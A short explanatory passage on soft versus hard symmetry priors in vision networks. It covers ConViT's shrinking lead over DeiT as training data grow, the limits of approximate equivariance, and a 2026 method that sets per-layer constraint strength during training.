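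A soft prior's gains over a plain transformer also shrink as data grow. ConViT led DeiT by 13 points when trained on 5 percent of ImageNet but by only 1.5 points on the full dataset, because a plain transformer learns much of the same structure from more images. A soft prior's advantage over a hard one should grow with data, but only if the hard prior's assumption is wrong enough to hurt performance. There is little sign that convolution's assumptions are that wrong for classifying photographs, since Smith and colleagues' convolutional networks still matched transformers after pretraining on four billion images.

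A soft symmetry is only approximate, which matters when a network has to handle cases outside its training data. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* found that a softly constrained network could narrow the error gap between familiar and unfamiliar orientations but never became exactly symmetric. Convolutional networks are not exactly symmetric in practice either, because of aliasing. Wilson cites a finding by Gruver and colleagues (2023) that trained vision transformers can be more translation equivariant than convolutional networks.

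Softening these assumptions also requires deciding how soft each one should be. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) notes that earlier methods had no principled way to choose which layers to relax or by how much, and that the best choice varies between models and tasks. It proposes an update rule that sets the amount for each layer during training by limiting the size of the layer's free weights according to how far the data depart from perfect symmetry. On perfectly symmetric data, the free weights shrink to zero.
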